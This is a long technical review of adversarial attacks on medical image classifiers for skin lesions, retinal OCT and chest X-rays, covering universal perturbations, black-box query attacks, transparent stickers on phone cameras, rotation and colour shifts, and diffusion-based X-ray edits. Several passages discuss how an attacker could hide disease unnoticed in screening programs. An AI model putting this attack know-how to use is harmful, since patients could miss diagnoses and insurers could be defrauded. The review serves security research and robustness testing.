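As in the earlier studies, random changes did far less damage. The differences between tasks are less meaningful than they seem, because these patterns tend to push most images into one or two diagnoses. The OCT test set has four classes of equal size, so a pattern that makes an accurate model label every scan "new vessels" changes only about 75% of its answers, and most of the OCT results are close to that maximum. Two-thirds of the skin images are ordinary moles, so a pattern that makes the model label every image as a rare diagnosis changes nearly every answer.

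If a pattern pushes every image into one of two equally sized classes, the fooling rate can't exceed 50%. Both VGG networks ended up at about that rate on X-rays. VGG16 classified most X-rays as pneumonia, an error that would send healthy people for treatment, while VGG19 classified most as normal, which would miss the disease. Inception-v3's fooling rate went well past 50%, so the same pattern must have caused errors in both directions, which no single pattern could do to a linear classifier.

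#### Targeted patterns

The success rate of a targeted attack includes images that the model already gave the target label. A pattern designed to make Inception-v3 classify chest X-rays as normal had a success rate of 96.1%, but a random pattern had a rate of 52.8%. If the X-rays already classified as normal stayed that way, the attack changed the label to normal for about 92% of the rest.

On X-rays, targeted patterns succeeded on at least 92% of images in both directions on all seven networks. On skin images, they made five networks classify at least 90% of images as melanoma, but the figure was only 40% for VGG16 and 65% for VGG19. Making networks classify OCT scans as normal was hardest, working on about 84% of scans for three networks and only 32% to 42% for the other four, where chance would give 25%. On X-rays, targeted patterns worked as well on the VGG networks as on the others,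 although Hirano and colleagues suggest that the VGG networks are relatively robust.

#### Size and visibility

Hirano and colleagues measure each pattern's size by straight-line distance, as a percentage of the size of an average image. The untargeted patterns were 4% for skin images and X-rays, and 6% for OCT scans. Counting one value per pixel in the grey images, the typical change was about 6.6 grey levels for skin, 5.5 for X-rays and 3.0 for OCT. The targeted patterns for skin and X-rays were half as large as the untargeted ones. The untargeted skin and X-ray patterns changed the images by more than twice the limit that Finlayson and colleagues probably set.

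The researchers judged their own patterns almost imperceptible. This is hard to reconcile with Bortsova and colleagues' finding that changes above 2.55 levels were noticeable on skin images and X-rays. But larger changes have an advantage for an attacker, because most of the pattern survives rounding to an 8-bit file.

#### Transfer and retraining

The patterns computed on Inception-v3 transferred poorly to other architectures, fooling them on about 45% of skin images, 10% of X-rays and 2% of OCT scans. The targeted ones did no better than chance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found much better transfer on everyday photographs from ImageNet, where a pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled every other network they tried on more than half the images. ImageNet's much larger number of classes may explain the difference. But medical patterns can transfer too. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks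 on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), one pattern computed on a large pretrained pathology model also degraded the performance of six others.

Hirano and colleagues also tried adversarial training on Inception-v3. They computed ten patterns, added them to half the training images, trained the model for five more passes through the data, and then computed a new pattern against the retrained model. They did this five times. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

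| Task | Untargeted: before | Untargeted: after | Targeted at disease: before | Targeted at disease: after | Chance level for targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 92.2% | 82.1% | about 95% | about 30% | about 10% |
| OCT | 70.2% | 13.1% | about 95% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Chest X-ray | 81.7% | 46.7% | about 95% | about 50% | about 50% |

The retrained model's apparent partial success against untargeted X-ray attacks came from calling most attacked X-rays normal. It stopped raising false alarms but still missed most of the pneumonia. The defence worked much better on OCT, although the model still diagnosed macular oedema in about 40% of normal scans. On skin images, each round of training mostly changed which wrong diagnosis the next pattern produced. The results for targeted attacks are more encouraging, but the researchers retrained only against patterns that create a serious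 diagnosis, not patterns that hide one.

### Patterns built from everyday photographs

Hospitals restrict access to their images, so an attacker may have none to build a pattern from. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) built patterns using 100,000 photographs from ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection, instead of medical images. They still used the medical model's weights and gradients, so the attack is white-box.

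A pneumonia classifier outputs a diagnosis for any image, even a photograph of a dog. It labeled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm then looked for a pattern that changed as many of these meaningless diagnoses as possible, and the researchers added that pattern to real X-rays.

Against Inception-v3, the patterns fooled the model on about 80% of skin images, 50% of X-rays and 40% to 60% of OCT scans. On skin images, the rates were roughly 70% for ResNet-50 and 30% to 50% for VGG16. Both models were fooled on roughly 60% to 70% of OCT scans and 50% of X-rays. The pattern size was again 4% for skin images and X-rays. For OCT, the researchers capped the change at any one pixel at 8% of the average image's maximum, or about 20 grey levels, which is a large change. The 50% rate on X-rays is again the highest possible with two equal classes. The model had classified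 most photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm could fool the model most often by pushing images towards "normal", and the resulting pattern made the model call most real X-rays normal.

Targeted patterns built from medical images succeeded at least 97% of the time at these sizes. The next table gives the results for patterns built from ImageNet, with results for random patterns in brackets.

| Desired answer | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
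|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: ordinary mole | 98.8% (64.1%) | 96.2% (70.2%) | 86.6% (73.3%) |
| Skin: melanoma | 97.1% (14.5%) | 96.0% (11.8%) | 10.5% (8.8%) |
| OCT: normal | 98.2% (27.6%) | 99.7% (29.3%) | 92.3% (26.5%) |
| OCT: new vessels | 99.2% (26.5%) | 35.5% (26.1%) | 98.3% (25.4%) |
| X-ray: no pneumonia | 97.6% (55.7%) | 100% (54.4%) | 95.7% (54.8%) |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 60.0% (45.0%) | 75.3% (46.1%) | 72.3% (44.1%) |

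Harmless diagnoses were easier to produce, which is bad for patients because those attacks hide disease. Minagi and colleagues think the pneumonia patterns did worse because most images already had that label, leaving the algorithm little to correct. They give the same explanation for normal OCT scans, but the patterns aimed at "normal" worked on at least 92% of the scans, so the explanation is incomplete.

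#### Is pretraining the reason?

All these classifiers started from ImageNet weights. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared networks before and after training on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They found that large networks such as ResNet-50 changed little, and that the lowest layers, which detect edges and simple textures, changed least. If those layers process a photograph of a dog and a chest X-ray in much the same way, a pattern that disrupts their processing of one should also disrupt their processing of the other.

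Minagi and colleagues tested this by training Inception-v3 from random weights. Even at twice the earlier size, ImageNet patterns fooled the new skin model on only 50.0% of images, compared with 92.7% for patterns made from medical images. For the X-ray model, the figures were 22.2% and 45.9%. These gaps support the pretraining explanation. On OCT, however, ImageNet patterns did as well as medical ones, at 75.3% and 74.5%. The cap there was 16%, about 40 grey levels, so the attack may have been too strong to show a difference. Pretraining can't be the full explanation, because a network trained without everyday photographs was still vulnerable to patterns built from them.

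Training from scratch may also reduce performance less than Bortsova and colleagues' results suggested. With a larger set of retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.964 for ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.967 with pretraining. With only 5,000 photographs the difference was larger (0.922 against 0.946), so small clinics would still lose some performance by training from scratch.

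### Without the weights

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, studied an attacker who has no access to the model's weights, gradients or training images, but can submit images and see the model's confidence in every diagnosis. The attacker also has 1,000 skin images, 800 OCT scans or 200 X-rays, which in the experiment came from the same datasets as the training images.

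The attacker builds the pattern by trial and error, adding a smooth, wave-shaped change to it and submitting all the images again. If the model's total confidence in its original answers falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries the opposite change, and then another wave.

The best version of the attack for each task fooled the three networks on 72% to 79% of skin images, 45% to 75% of OCT scans and 44% to 51% of X-rays. Patterns meant to produce a serious diagnosis succeeded 61% to 81% of the time for melanoma and more than 90% of the time for pneumonia and for new vessels in the retina. Patterns meant to hide disease mostly failed. On OCT scans, they did no better than chance on any network, and only one of the three X-ray models, VGG16, reliably classified attacked images as normal (97.4%). This attacker could fake evidence for an insurance claim more easily than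 make a screening program miss disease.

The search ran for up to 5,000 rounds, with up to two tries per round on every image, or as many as 10 million submissions for the skin task and 2 million for X-rays. At one per second, the X-ray search would take 23 days. Koga and Takemoto argue that the number hardly matters because the attacker needs to run the search only once. But a commercial service that limits or monitors submissions would probably notice, and one that returns only a diagnosis, without confidence scores, would block this version of the attack. Arakelyan and colleagues put the usual number of submissions for attacks that query the target at 1,000 to 100,000 per image, so a pattern that took 10 million would save submissions only after 100 to 10,000 images.

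An attacker could instead try to build the pattern on the public pretrained network, without the queries. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes an earlier method that does this. On everyday photographs, the backbone attack that Arakelyan and colleagues tested worked well, but Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found that success depends on how developers later train the model. Under their attacks, models had an accuracy of 10% to 16% when developers had added only a few trainable weights, but 84% to 92% when developers had retrained everything, as Hirano and Minagi's group did. Both studies computed a separate perturbation for each image, which is easier than finding one pattern that works on many images.

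### What the attacker gains

With a stored pattern, the attacker no longer needs to see the image in advance or run a model during the attack. A few lines of malicious code could add the pattern to every picture that passes through. This matters more than the reduction in computation that Hirano and colleagues stress, which is small because PGD on a single image is already quick. The attacker also needs less medical data, at least if they have the model's weights, and many research models are public.

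Using the same pattern on every patient can expose the attack. If a clinic's software suddenly finds new vessels in nearly every retina, staff will suspect a fault within hours. A pattern that makes the software report "normal" is much safer for the attacker in a screening program, where most patients are healthy and a day without positive results may not seem unusual.

The pattern also has to reach the model intact. In all three medical studies, the researchers used software to add it to images already at the model's input size, 299 × 299 pixels. A hospital's original image is usually larger, and the software may crop, shrink or compress it first, which would shift or blur a pattern added earlier. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not withstand resizing or flipping. Finlayson and colleagues computed their patch to work at many positions and sizes, but these universal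 algorithms include no step to prepare the pattern for such changes. An attacker could avoid the problem by adding the pattern just before the model reads the image, but someone with that much control over the hospital's software could probably change the diagnosis directly.

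## Physical tests, phone apps and everyday image changes

The attacks described so far all alter an image after a camera or scanner has recorded it, so the attacker needs access to the files or the software. An attacker who can reach only the patient or the camera has to change what the camera records. Images also vary in ordinary clinical work, where no two photographs of the same mole are identical.

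### Ink and scale bars

Doctors often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole so that the surgeon removes the right one, and many dermoscopic pictures include a scale bar. Neither affects whether the mole is cancerous, but a network can learn to use them. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, describe earlier findings that melanoma models relied on surgical markings instead of medical features such as a lesion's asymmetry.

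Products on the market have the same weakness. *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs* reports that Winkler and colleagues found that surgical ink lowered the specificity of commercial systems, so they cleared fewer benign lesions. This is probably because doctors mark the moles that worry them, so ink appears more often beside melanomas in the training images. Suppose ink appears in 30% of the melanoma pictures and 10% of the mole pictures. Ink then triples the odds of melanoma. If the lesion's appearance alone suggests a 30% probability of melanoma, or odds of 3 to 7, ink raises the odds to 9 to 7, or 56%, and the system's answer changes from benign to melanoma. That inference is correct for the training images, but it fails in a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it.

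To measure the effect of a mark, researchers need pictures that differ only in that mark. One study, described in Physician's Weekly, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, on seven sets of pictures of the same 130 lesions, with and without digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers. Jin and Ghassemi used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add one kind of mark at a time to pictures from three public datasets.

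Ink beside a mole is an attack only if someone puts it there to change the AI's answer. A pen might be all a doctor needs to commit the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues had in mind, which was getting an insurer's software to approve unnecessary surgery.

### Transparent stickers on phone cameras

A faint perturbation like those PGD computes may not survive being photographed. If it raises one pixel by 2 grey levels and lowers the next by 2, a camera whose pixels don't line up exactly with the pattern blends the two values, and the changes cancel. A soft tint that raises a whole region by 2 levels remains after the same blending. A sticker on the lens produces this kind of tint because it is too close to the camera to be in focus. The sticker also affects every picture the camera takes, which makes it a physical version of a universal perturbation.

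Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, tested such stickers on three publicly available apps. In September 2024 they searched the Google and Apple app stores for "skin cancer" and chose apps whose descriptions mentioned neural networks. The sample is small, since Dermatology Times reported a 2026 count of 38 AI apps for detecting skin cancer.

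| App | Possible answers | Accuracy stated by developer | Test images (melanomas, moles) | Accuracy without sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | Melanoma or not | 96.8% | 100, 50 | 75.3% |
| SkiniveMD | More than 50 skin conditions | About 90% | 20, 20 | 57.5% |
| Blemish Types | Seven diagnoses | 70.5% | 20, 20 | 85.0% |

Oda and Takemoto tested the apps by pointing a tablet at a monitor showing images from the public ISIC 2018 dataset, from a fixed distance and under constant light. Two of the apps may have done much worse than their developers had stated because the tablet was pointed at images on a screen instead of at patients.

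The attack was black-box. Oda and Takemoto trained eleven surrogate networks on 7,000 other images from the same dataset, used each to compute a pattern of faint coloured dots, and printed the patterns on clear film. They didn't use the apps' answers to improve the patterns. The table shows the errors with the sticker made using ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

| App | Melanoma errors, no sticker | Melanoma errors, sticker | Mole errors, no sticker | Mole errors, sticker |
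|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| SkiniveMD | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Blemish Types | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With this sticker, all three apps misclassified many more melanomas but no more moles.

#### What the 50–80% range counts

Oda and Takemoto give the success rate as 50–80% for melanoma images across the three apps. This range overstates the attack's effect because it includes melanomas that an app misclassified even without a sticker. SkiniveMD misclassified 60% of the melanomas without one, so a sticker with no effect would have had a success rate of 60%. Two of the eleven stickers scored exactly 60%. Curl and colleagues' success rates had the same flaw, but unlike them, Oda and Takemoto published the error rates without an attack.

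They also counted only the melanomas that each app had classified correctly at first. The ResNet-18 sticker changed DermoApp's answer on 51 of 67 images (76%), SkiniveMD's on 7 of 8 (88%) and Blemish Types' on 9 of 17 (53%). The DermoApp figure is the most reliable because it is based on the most images. SkiniveMD was tested on only eight, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 98%.

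The researchers tried each image up to three times, and for DermoApp and Blemish Types they generally counted the image as misclassified if any attempt gave a wrong answer. This makes the apps look less accurate than they would to someone who takes one picture. For example, if an app has a 20% chance of being wrong on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error in three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The same rule seems to have applied with and without the stickers, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference in error rates between the two conditions.

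#### Why the moles seemed to resist

The sticker pushed DermoApp towards "not melanoma". Without it, the app called 67 of the 100 melanomas and 4 of the 50 moles "melanoma". With it, the numbers were 17 and 3. Since "not melanoma" is the correct answer for a mole, a push in that direction can't cause errors on moles. For DermoApp, this is a simpler explanation than Oda and Takemoto's description of the mole images as more resilient. Many of the universal perturbations in the previous section also pushed most images towards one answer.

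For patients this is the dangerous direction, because someone whose melanoma gets a reassuring answer may not see a doctor at all.

#### Did the pattern matter?

Oda and Takemoto showed on their own networks that the computed pattern caused the extra errors. When they used software to add dots with random positions and colours, the networks were wrong on 15% to 25% of images, about as often as without dots. Patterns computed from the best surrogates caused errors on more than 80% of images for most networks.

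Oda and Takemoto report no control test of the apps with random dots or a blank film, and the results give some reason to doubt that the exact pattern mattered for the apps. The next table compares four of the surrogates. The second column gives the average error rate of the other ten networks when they added the pattern to images in software, and the remaining columns give the share of melanomas that each app got wrong.

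| Surrogate | Other networks, in software | DermoApp | SkiniveMD | Blemish Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | – | 33% | 60% | 15% |
| ResNet-18 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 60% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83% | 77% | 80% | 70% |
| MobileNetV3 | 45% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| ViT-Base-16 | 44% | 86% | 60% | 60% |

In software, the patterns from MobileNetV3 and ViT-Base-16 caused about half as many errors as the other two. On the apps, MobileNetV3's did almost as well as the best, and ViT-Base-16's did the most damage of all eleven to DermoApp. If the apps were responding to the details of each pattern, these two should have done clearly worse there too. The results would also fit a simpler cause, such as a slight haze or tint that every sticker adds. The comparison is rough, because the software figures cover all seven diagnoses and the app figures cover only melanoma.

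Oda and Takemoto tried different films and got similar success rates, which they take as a sign that the dots matter more than the material. But this doesn't show what a film without dots would do, which could be tested in an afternoon. If a blank film does as much harm, the apps have a more ordinary problem, because a cheap lens protector or a greasy thumbprint might also make them miss a melanoma.

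Oda and Takemoto call their study the first to show such weaknesses in medical imaging systems under real-world attack conditions. Kügler and colleagues had earlier used physical markings to attack networks that read dermoscopic images, so the study is new in its target, software that people were already using. The attack still needs to be tested on real skin with a handheld phone.

### Colour balance and rotation

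Some image changes that can mislead a network are too ordinary to look like tampering. Du-Harpur and colleagues trained a network to separate melanomas from benign moles, then changed the colour balance or rotation of the pictures until it gave wrong answers. They found similar weaknesses when they retrained the network on different data, so the problem was not limited to one set of training images. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) summarises their findings, which they published as a letter in a dermatology journal.

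The perturbation budget ε is a poor measure of such changes. A brown pixel might have values of 150 for red, 100 for green and 80 for blue. Warmer light might raise the red by 5% and lower the blue by 5%, giving 157.5, 100 and 76. The red value has moved by 7.5 grey levels, about three times the limit that Finlayson and colleagues probably set, but a doctor would see the same mole. Rotation can change pixel values even more. If a pixel at the mole's edge shows pale skin at 200, a small turn can replace it with dark pigment at 80, a change of 120 levels with no medical significance.

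Rotating a photograph of a mole cannot change the correct diagnosis, because a mole has no top or bottom. But doctors do use colour, and a large enough colour shift could hide a blue or red area that they would want to see. So a wrong answer is clearly the network's fault only when the colour shift is small.

Convolutional networks, the type used in most of these studies, can be sensitive to rotation because they slide small pattern detectors across the picture without turning them. A detector for a vertical edge works equally well in the top left corner and in the middle, but it barely responds to the same edge lying on its side. The network has to learn a separate detector for that, and it does so only if the training images make it useful.

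Healio also reports that the accuracy of skin cancer networks varied between pictures taken with an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, and that colour balance may explain part of the difference. Du-Harpur and colleagues therefore recommend standardising how clinics take pictures and retraining the networks on altered images.

### Several photographs of the same mole

If a doctor photographs the same mole twice, the software should give the same answer both times. Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues, in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021), tested this with three common network designs that they had trained to tell melanomas from moles. One test set contained artificially altered images, such as rotated or zoomed versions, and the other contained several real photographs of each lesion. All three networks changed some of their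 answers on both sets.

They also tried three remedies. The first was to train on more altered copies of the images. The second, test-time augmentation, runs several altered copies of the patient's picture through the network and combines the answers. The third, anti-aliasing, changes how the network shrinks an image internally.

When a network shrinks an image, a tiny shift in the picture can change the result. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the network keeps the larger value from each pair (max-pooling), the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the camera moves slightly and the row shifts by one pixel to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the new pairs give 1, 1, 1, 1. A shift that nobody would notice has doubled the total from 2 to 4, and later layers work with that larger signal. Anti-aliasing takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, blurs the result and only then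 discards every second value. With a common blur, and treating the row as repeating, the first picture gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted one gives 0.75 four times, so both add up to 3.

All three remedies made the answers steadier without reducing the networks' accuracy, but none fully solved the problem. They helped much more with the artificial changes than with the real photographs, where the improvement was minor. This makes sense because a developer can train a network on rotated copies, but two real photographs also differ in focus, lighting and how hard the instrument presses on the skin. A developer who tests only with rotated and zoomed copies will therefore overestimate how steady the product is in a clinic.

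Later that year, the same group released a public test, described in Maron, Schlager and colleagues' *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. The first set has 319 images from an archive in Munich, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The second has artificially degraded versions of these images, to test accuracy on poor pictures. The third has slightly changed versions, to test whether a network's answer stays the same. The researchers keep the diagnoses secret and score the results themselves, so developers can't train on the answers. All four networks the researchers tried had trouble with both altered sets.

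Accuracy and steadiness need separate tests. A program that labels every lesion benign never changes its answer, so it would get a perfect score for steadiness while missing all 194 melanomas.

#### A certified product

In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*, a 2026 conference poster from Heidelberg, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a product that clinics can buy. They used 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions, 74 of them malignant. The images varied in zoom and in rotation by quarter turns, and some were simple repeats. On the first image of each lesion, the product correctly classified 91.9% of the malignant lesions and 87.8% of the benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.947.

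The product's malignancy score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.10 across images of the same lesion. The answer changed between benign and malignant in 7.5% of images. Agreement was best when the researchers retook the picture without changing the zoom or angle.

Zimmermann and colleagues call this high robustness, which is fair compared with the collapses under PGD. But a 7.5% chance that the next picture gives a different answer is not small when the error rate on the first images was 11.4% (about 44 wrong answers out of 385). The conditions were also favourable, since the team used a fixed procedure and a camera system from the software's maker. Pictures taken in a hurry with a hand-held device would probably vary more.

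#### Two products in Basel

In Basel, Goessinger, Cerminara and colleagues tested the consistency of two commercial networks during real appointments. Doctors took five consecutive dermoscopic images of each lesion on the patients' torsos. The images are public in the ISIC Archive as *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, so anyone developing a skin classifier can now run the same test. The dataset contains 117 series showing 116 lesions in 66 patients.

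The study's biopsy rule shows one way to handle unsteady scores. Doctors took a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a network gave two elevated risk scores in a row. How much requiring a second high score helps depends on how often a network's answer changes between pictures.

The Heidelberg figures allow a rough estimate for a different product, which wrongly flagged 12.2% of benign lesions on one picture. If errors on two pictures were independent, only 1.5% would be flagged twice (0.122 × 0.122). But the answer changed between pictures only 7.5% of the time. If that rate holds for benign lesions, and changes in each direction are equally common, about 3.75% would be flagged on the first picture and cleared on the second, leaving about 8.5% flagged twice. The second picture would therefore remove less than a third of the false alarms, because most of them come from lesions that the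 network misjudges every time.

By the same reasoning, requiring two flags would also lower the share of malignant lesions detected from 91.9% to about 88%. In Basel, a doctor's own suspicion could still lead to a biopsy of a missed lesion, but someone using an app at home has no doctor checking the result.

### Looking for the worst picture, or taking the next one

PGD searches for the most damaging change within a limit, whereas the changes in a clinic's photographs are not chosen to cause errors. For pixel-level perturbations, this makes an enormous difference, as the linear classifier in the first section showed.

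Rotating an image involves choosing only one number, the angle. Suppose a network classifies a melanoma correctly at 351 of 360 whole-degree angles and wrongly at the other nine. The network fails a worst-case test on this image because at least one angle produces an error, but it scores 97.5% on a test that uses random angles. Even without an attacker, the network would miss an average of two or three out of 100 such melanomas if each were photographed once at a random angle.

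An attacker could easily find angles that fool the network by trial and error. If 2.5% of angles fool it, someone who tried 100 random angles on one mole would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). They would not need gradients, a surrogate model or any knowledge of machine learning. Colour balance would be similarly easy to search because it has only two or three numbers to adjust.

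The simplest version of this attack is to keep taking photographs. If each new picture had an independent 7.5% chance of a different result, six more pictures would produce at least one change 37% of the time. The changes are probably concentrated in borderline cases, so the real figure is higher for those and lower for a typical mole. A patient who wants reassurance may do this innocently, by retaking the picture until the app classifies the mole as harmless. An insurer that receives only the final picture can't tell how many others the patient took.

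Repeated photographs show how often patients will get an unreliable answer when nobody interferes. For most clinics, this is more urgent to know than the result of a worst-case search, which matters when someone has both a reason to change the answer and a way to alter the picture.

### Retinal cameras and X-ray machines

All of these tests used skin images, so they give no direct evidence about products that screen retinal photographs or read chest X-rays, and their error rates should not be applied to those products.

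Some of these mechanisms could also affect retinal photographs and chest X-rays. A film or smear on a retinal camera's lens would tint every picture, although a screening product may reject poor-quality images before grading them. A trained operator and a fixed camera should also produce less variation than a phone at home. An X-ray machine has no lens to put a sticker on, but a chest drain in an X-ray is similar to surgical ink beside a mole, because both are there after a doctor has acted on a suspicion. At least one well-known classifier did notably better on collapsed lungs when a drain was present.

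The Basel design would be easy to repeat in retinal screening. An operator could take five photographs of the same eye within a few minutes, and the clinic could count how often the product changes its answer. The test matters most for systems that work without a clinician. Chest X-rays are harder to test this way because each extra exposure adds radiation. Researchers would have to rely on repeat X-rays that doctors ordered for other reasons, and by then the patient's lungs may have changed.

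## What clinicians notice in altered images

In many clinics, a doctor looks at the same image as the software, so an attack that fools the model may still fail. If a perturbation makes the model miss a collapsed lung that is still visible, a radiologist who reads the X-ray can overrule the software. But the radiologist can't see the collapsed lung if the attacker has edited it out of the image.

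### How researchers decide that a change is invisible

Researchers have mostly relied on their own eyes or a similarity score to decide whether a perturbation was visible, though Allyn and colleagues ran a test with two observers. With the nearly transparent stickers on phone cameras, the app's user rather than a doctor would have to notice the alteration.

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) measured how strong an attack must be before it visibly alters microscope images of kidney cancer. They applied PGD to three images at 50 strengths, from ε = 0 to 0.5, and a doctor who didn't know the strengths marked each result as visibly noisy or not. The threshold was ε = 0.19 for perturbations computed on a ResNet and 0.13 for those computed on a vision transformer, which analyses an image as a set of patches.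 If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these are changes of 48 and 33 grey levels out of 255. An attack at ε = 0.0015, less than half a grey level on that scale, lowered the ResNet's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.429.

By this measure, an attacker could make changes a hundred times larger than necessary before anyone noticed. But the threshold comes from one doctor and three images, and it seems high. Bortsova and colleagues noticed changes of less than 8 levels on pathology images when they had the originals for comparison. Clinicians normally have no original, so changes are harder to see in practice.

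### What SSIM measures

Reader studies take time and money, so many researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead. It compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image, the formula is:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance (how much the pixels differ from that average), and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1.

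The same perturbation gets different SSIM scores on different tissue. Suppose FGSM changes every pixel by 2.55 grey levels, in a pattern unrelated to the tissue, without changing the average brightness. With the usual C₂ of 58.5, a smooth window whose pixels typically vary by 2 levels scores 0.91, while a textured one whose pixels vary by 20 levels scores 0.99. This fits what people see, since noise stands out against a smooth background. Bortsova and colleagues' SSIM scores also differed between image types.

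Averaging over the whole image is a bigger problem. If an attacker erases a lung nodule and similarity falls to 0.2 in the 1% of windows that contained it, the average is still 0.992. Faint, harmless noise across the whole image could easily score lower. SSIM can also be too strict. According to *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on retinal photographs, a slight shift of the image lowers the score even when it hardly affects quality.

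Something similar happened with software that reconstructs sharper brain scans. In *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (2026), one method scored well on SSIM and similar measures in several simulated tests, but seven neuroradiologists who assessed 44 cases rated its images below a competitor's. The method's errors included merging an artery with the structures next to it. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) also warns that SSIM scores usually don't match human readers' judgments.

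Bortsova and colleagues point out that there is no accepted SSIM value above which a change counts as invisible. Researchers who need a threshold choose their own. *VSF-Med* (2025), a framework for testing medical models that take both images and text, sets its limit at 0.85 to ensure that people can't see the changes. As written, however, the rule accepts images that score 0.85 or less, which are the more heavily altered ones. The rule was presumably meant to be the reverse, but even then, nothing shows that a doctor would overlook a change that scores 0.86.

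### When only the model is wrong

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026), Pal, Narayanan and colleagues tried to fool classifiers with X-rays that still look ordinary, without the grainy noise that pixel attacks can leave. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures with guidance from a text prompt.

The attack first compresses the X-ray into a numerical code, z₀, and mixes in random noise, n:

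z = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · n

The generator estimates the noise and subtracts its estimate, n̂, to recover the code, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Rearranging the formulas gives the recovered code:

ẑ₀ = z₀ + √((1 − α)/α) · (n − n̂)

A perfect estimate of the noise returns the original code, but the estimate also depends on the prompt, "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which t is a made-up word. The attacker uses the classifier's gradients to adjust how the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, represents t. This steers the errors in the noise estimate towards changes that make the classifier fail. At α = 0.9, a third of the error reaches the recovered code, and at α = 0.5 all of it does. The attacker doesn't change the generator or the classifier, or edit pixels directly. If several versions fool the classifier, the method keeps the one closest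 to the original.

Pal and colleagues attacked three network designs on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (in which part of the lung loses its air) and labeling 15 chest conditions. The table gives the AUROC under each attack and the average SSIM of the altered images.

| Attack | Atelectasis: DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet | 15 conditions: DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
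| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | – |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column of the table and changed the images least, but the competing attacks look far too weak. PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis by only 0.01, although Pal and colleagues could see its effect on the images. Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD attack lowered the AUROC on chest X-rays to 0.000 with faint changes. Pal and colleagues don't state the budgets for FGSM and PGD. They may have computed those perturbations on DenseNet and transferred them to the other two networks, which would explain the atelectasis results. Either way, the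 table doesn't show that diffusion attacks are stronger than a well-run PGD attack.

Pal and colleagues also needed a control that rebuilt the same X-rays with an ordinary prompt. Compressing and rebuilding an X-ray loses some detail whatever the prompt, and that loss alone could lower the AUROC. It can't alone explain an AUROC of 0.39, which is clearly below guessing, but it could explain most of the results for the 15 conditions, which are close to 0.5.

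A clinician then assessed the diffusion images, and their reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis task but only 73.8% in the task with 15 conditions. So about a quarter of the images in the harder task may no longer have shown the original diagnosis, and a model that changed its answer on them was not necessarily wrong. Some of the clinician's changed readings may be ordinary inconsistency, because doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. The number of such cases is unknown, because there was only one clinician, the number of images was not stated, and there were no repeat readings of unaltered X-rays.

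For atelectasis, at least, the result suggests that a radiologist reading the X-ray independently would usually reach the same diagnosis as before the attack.

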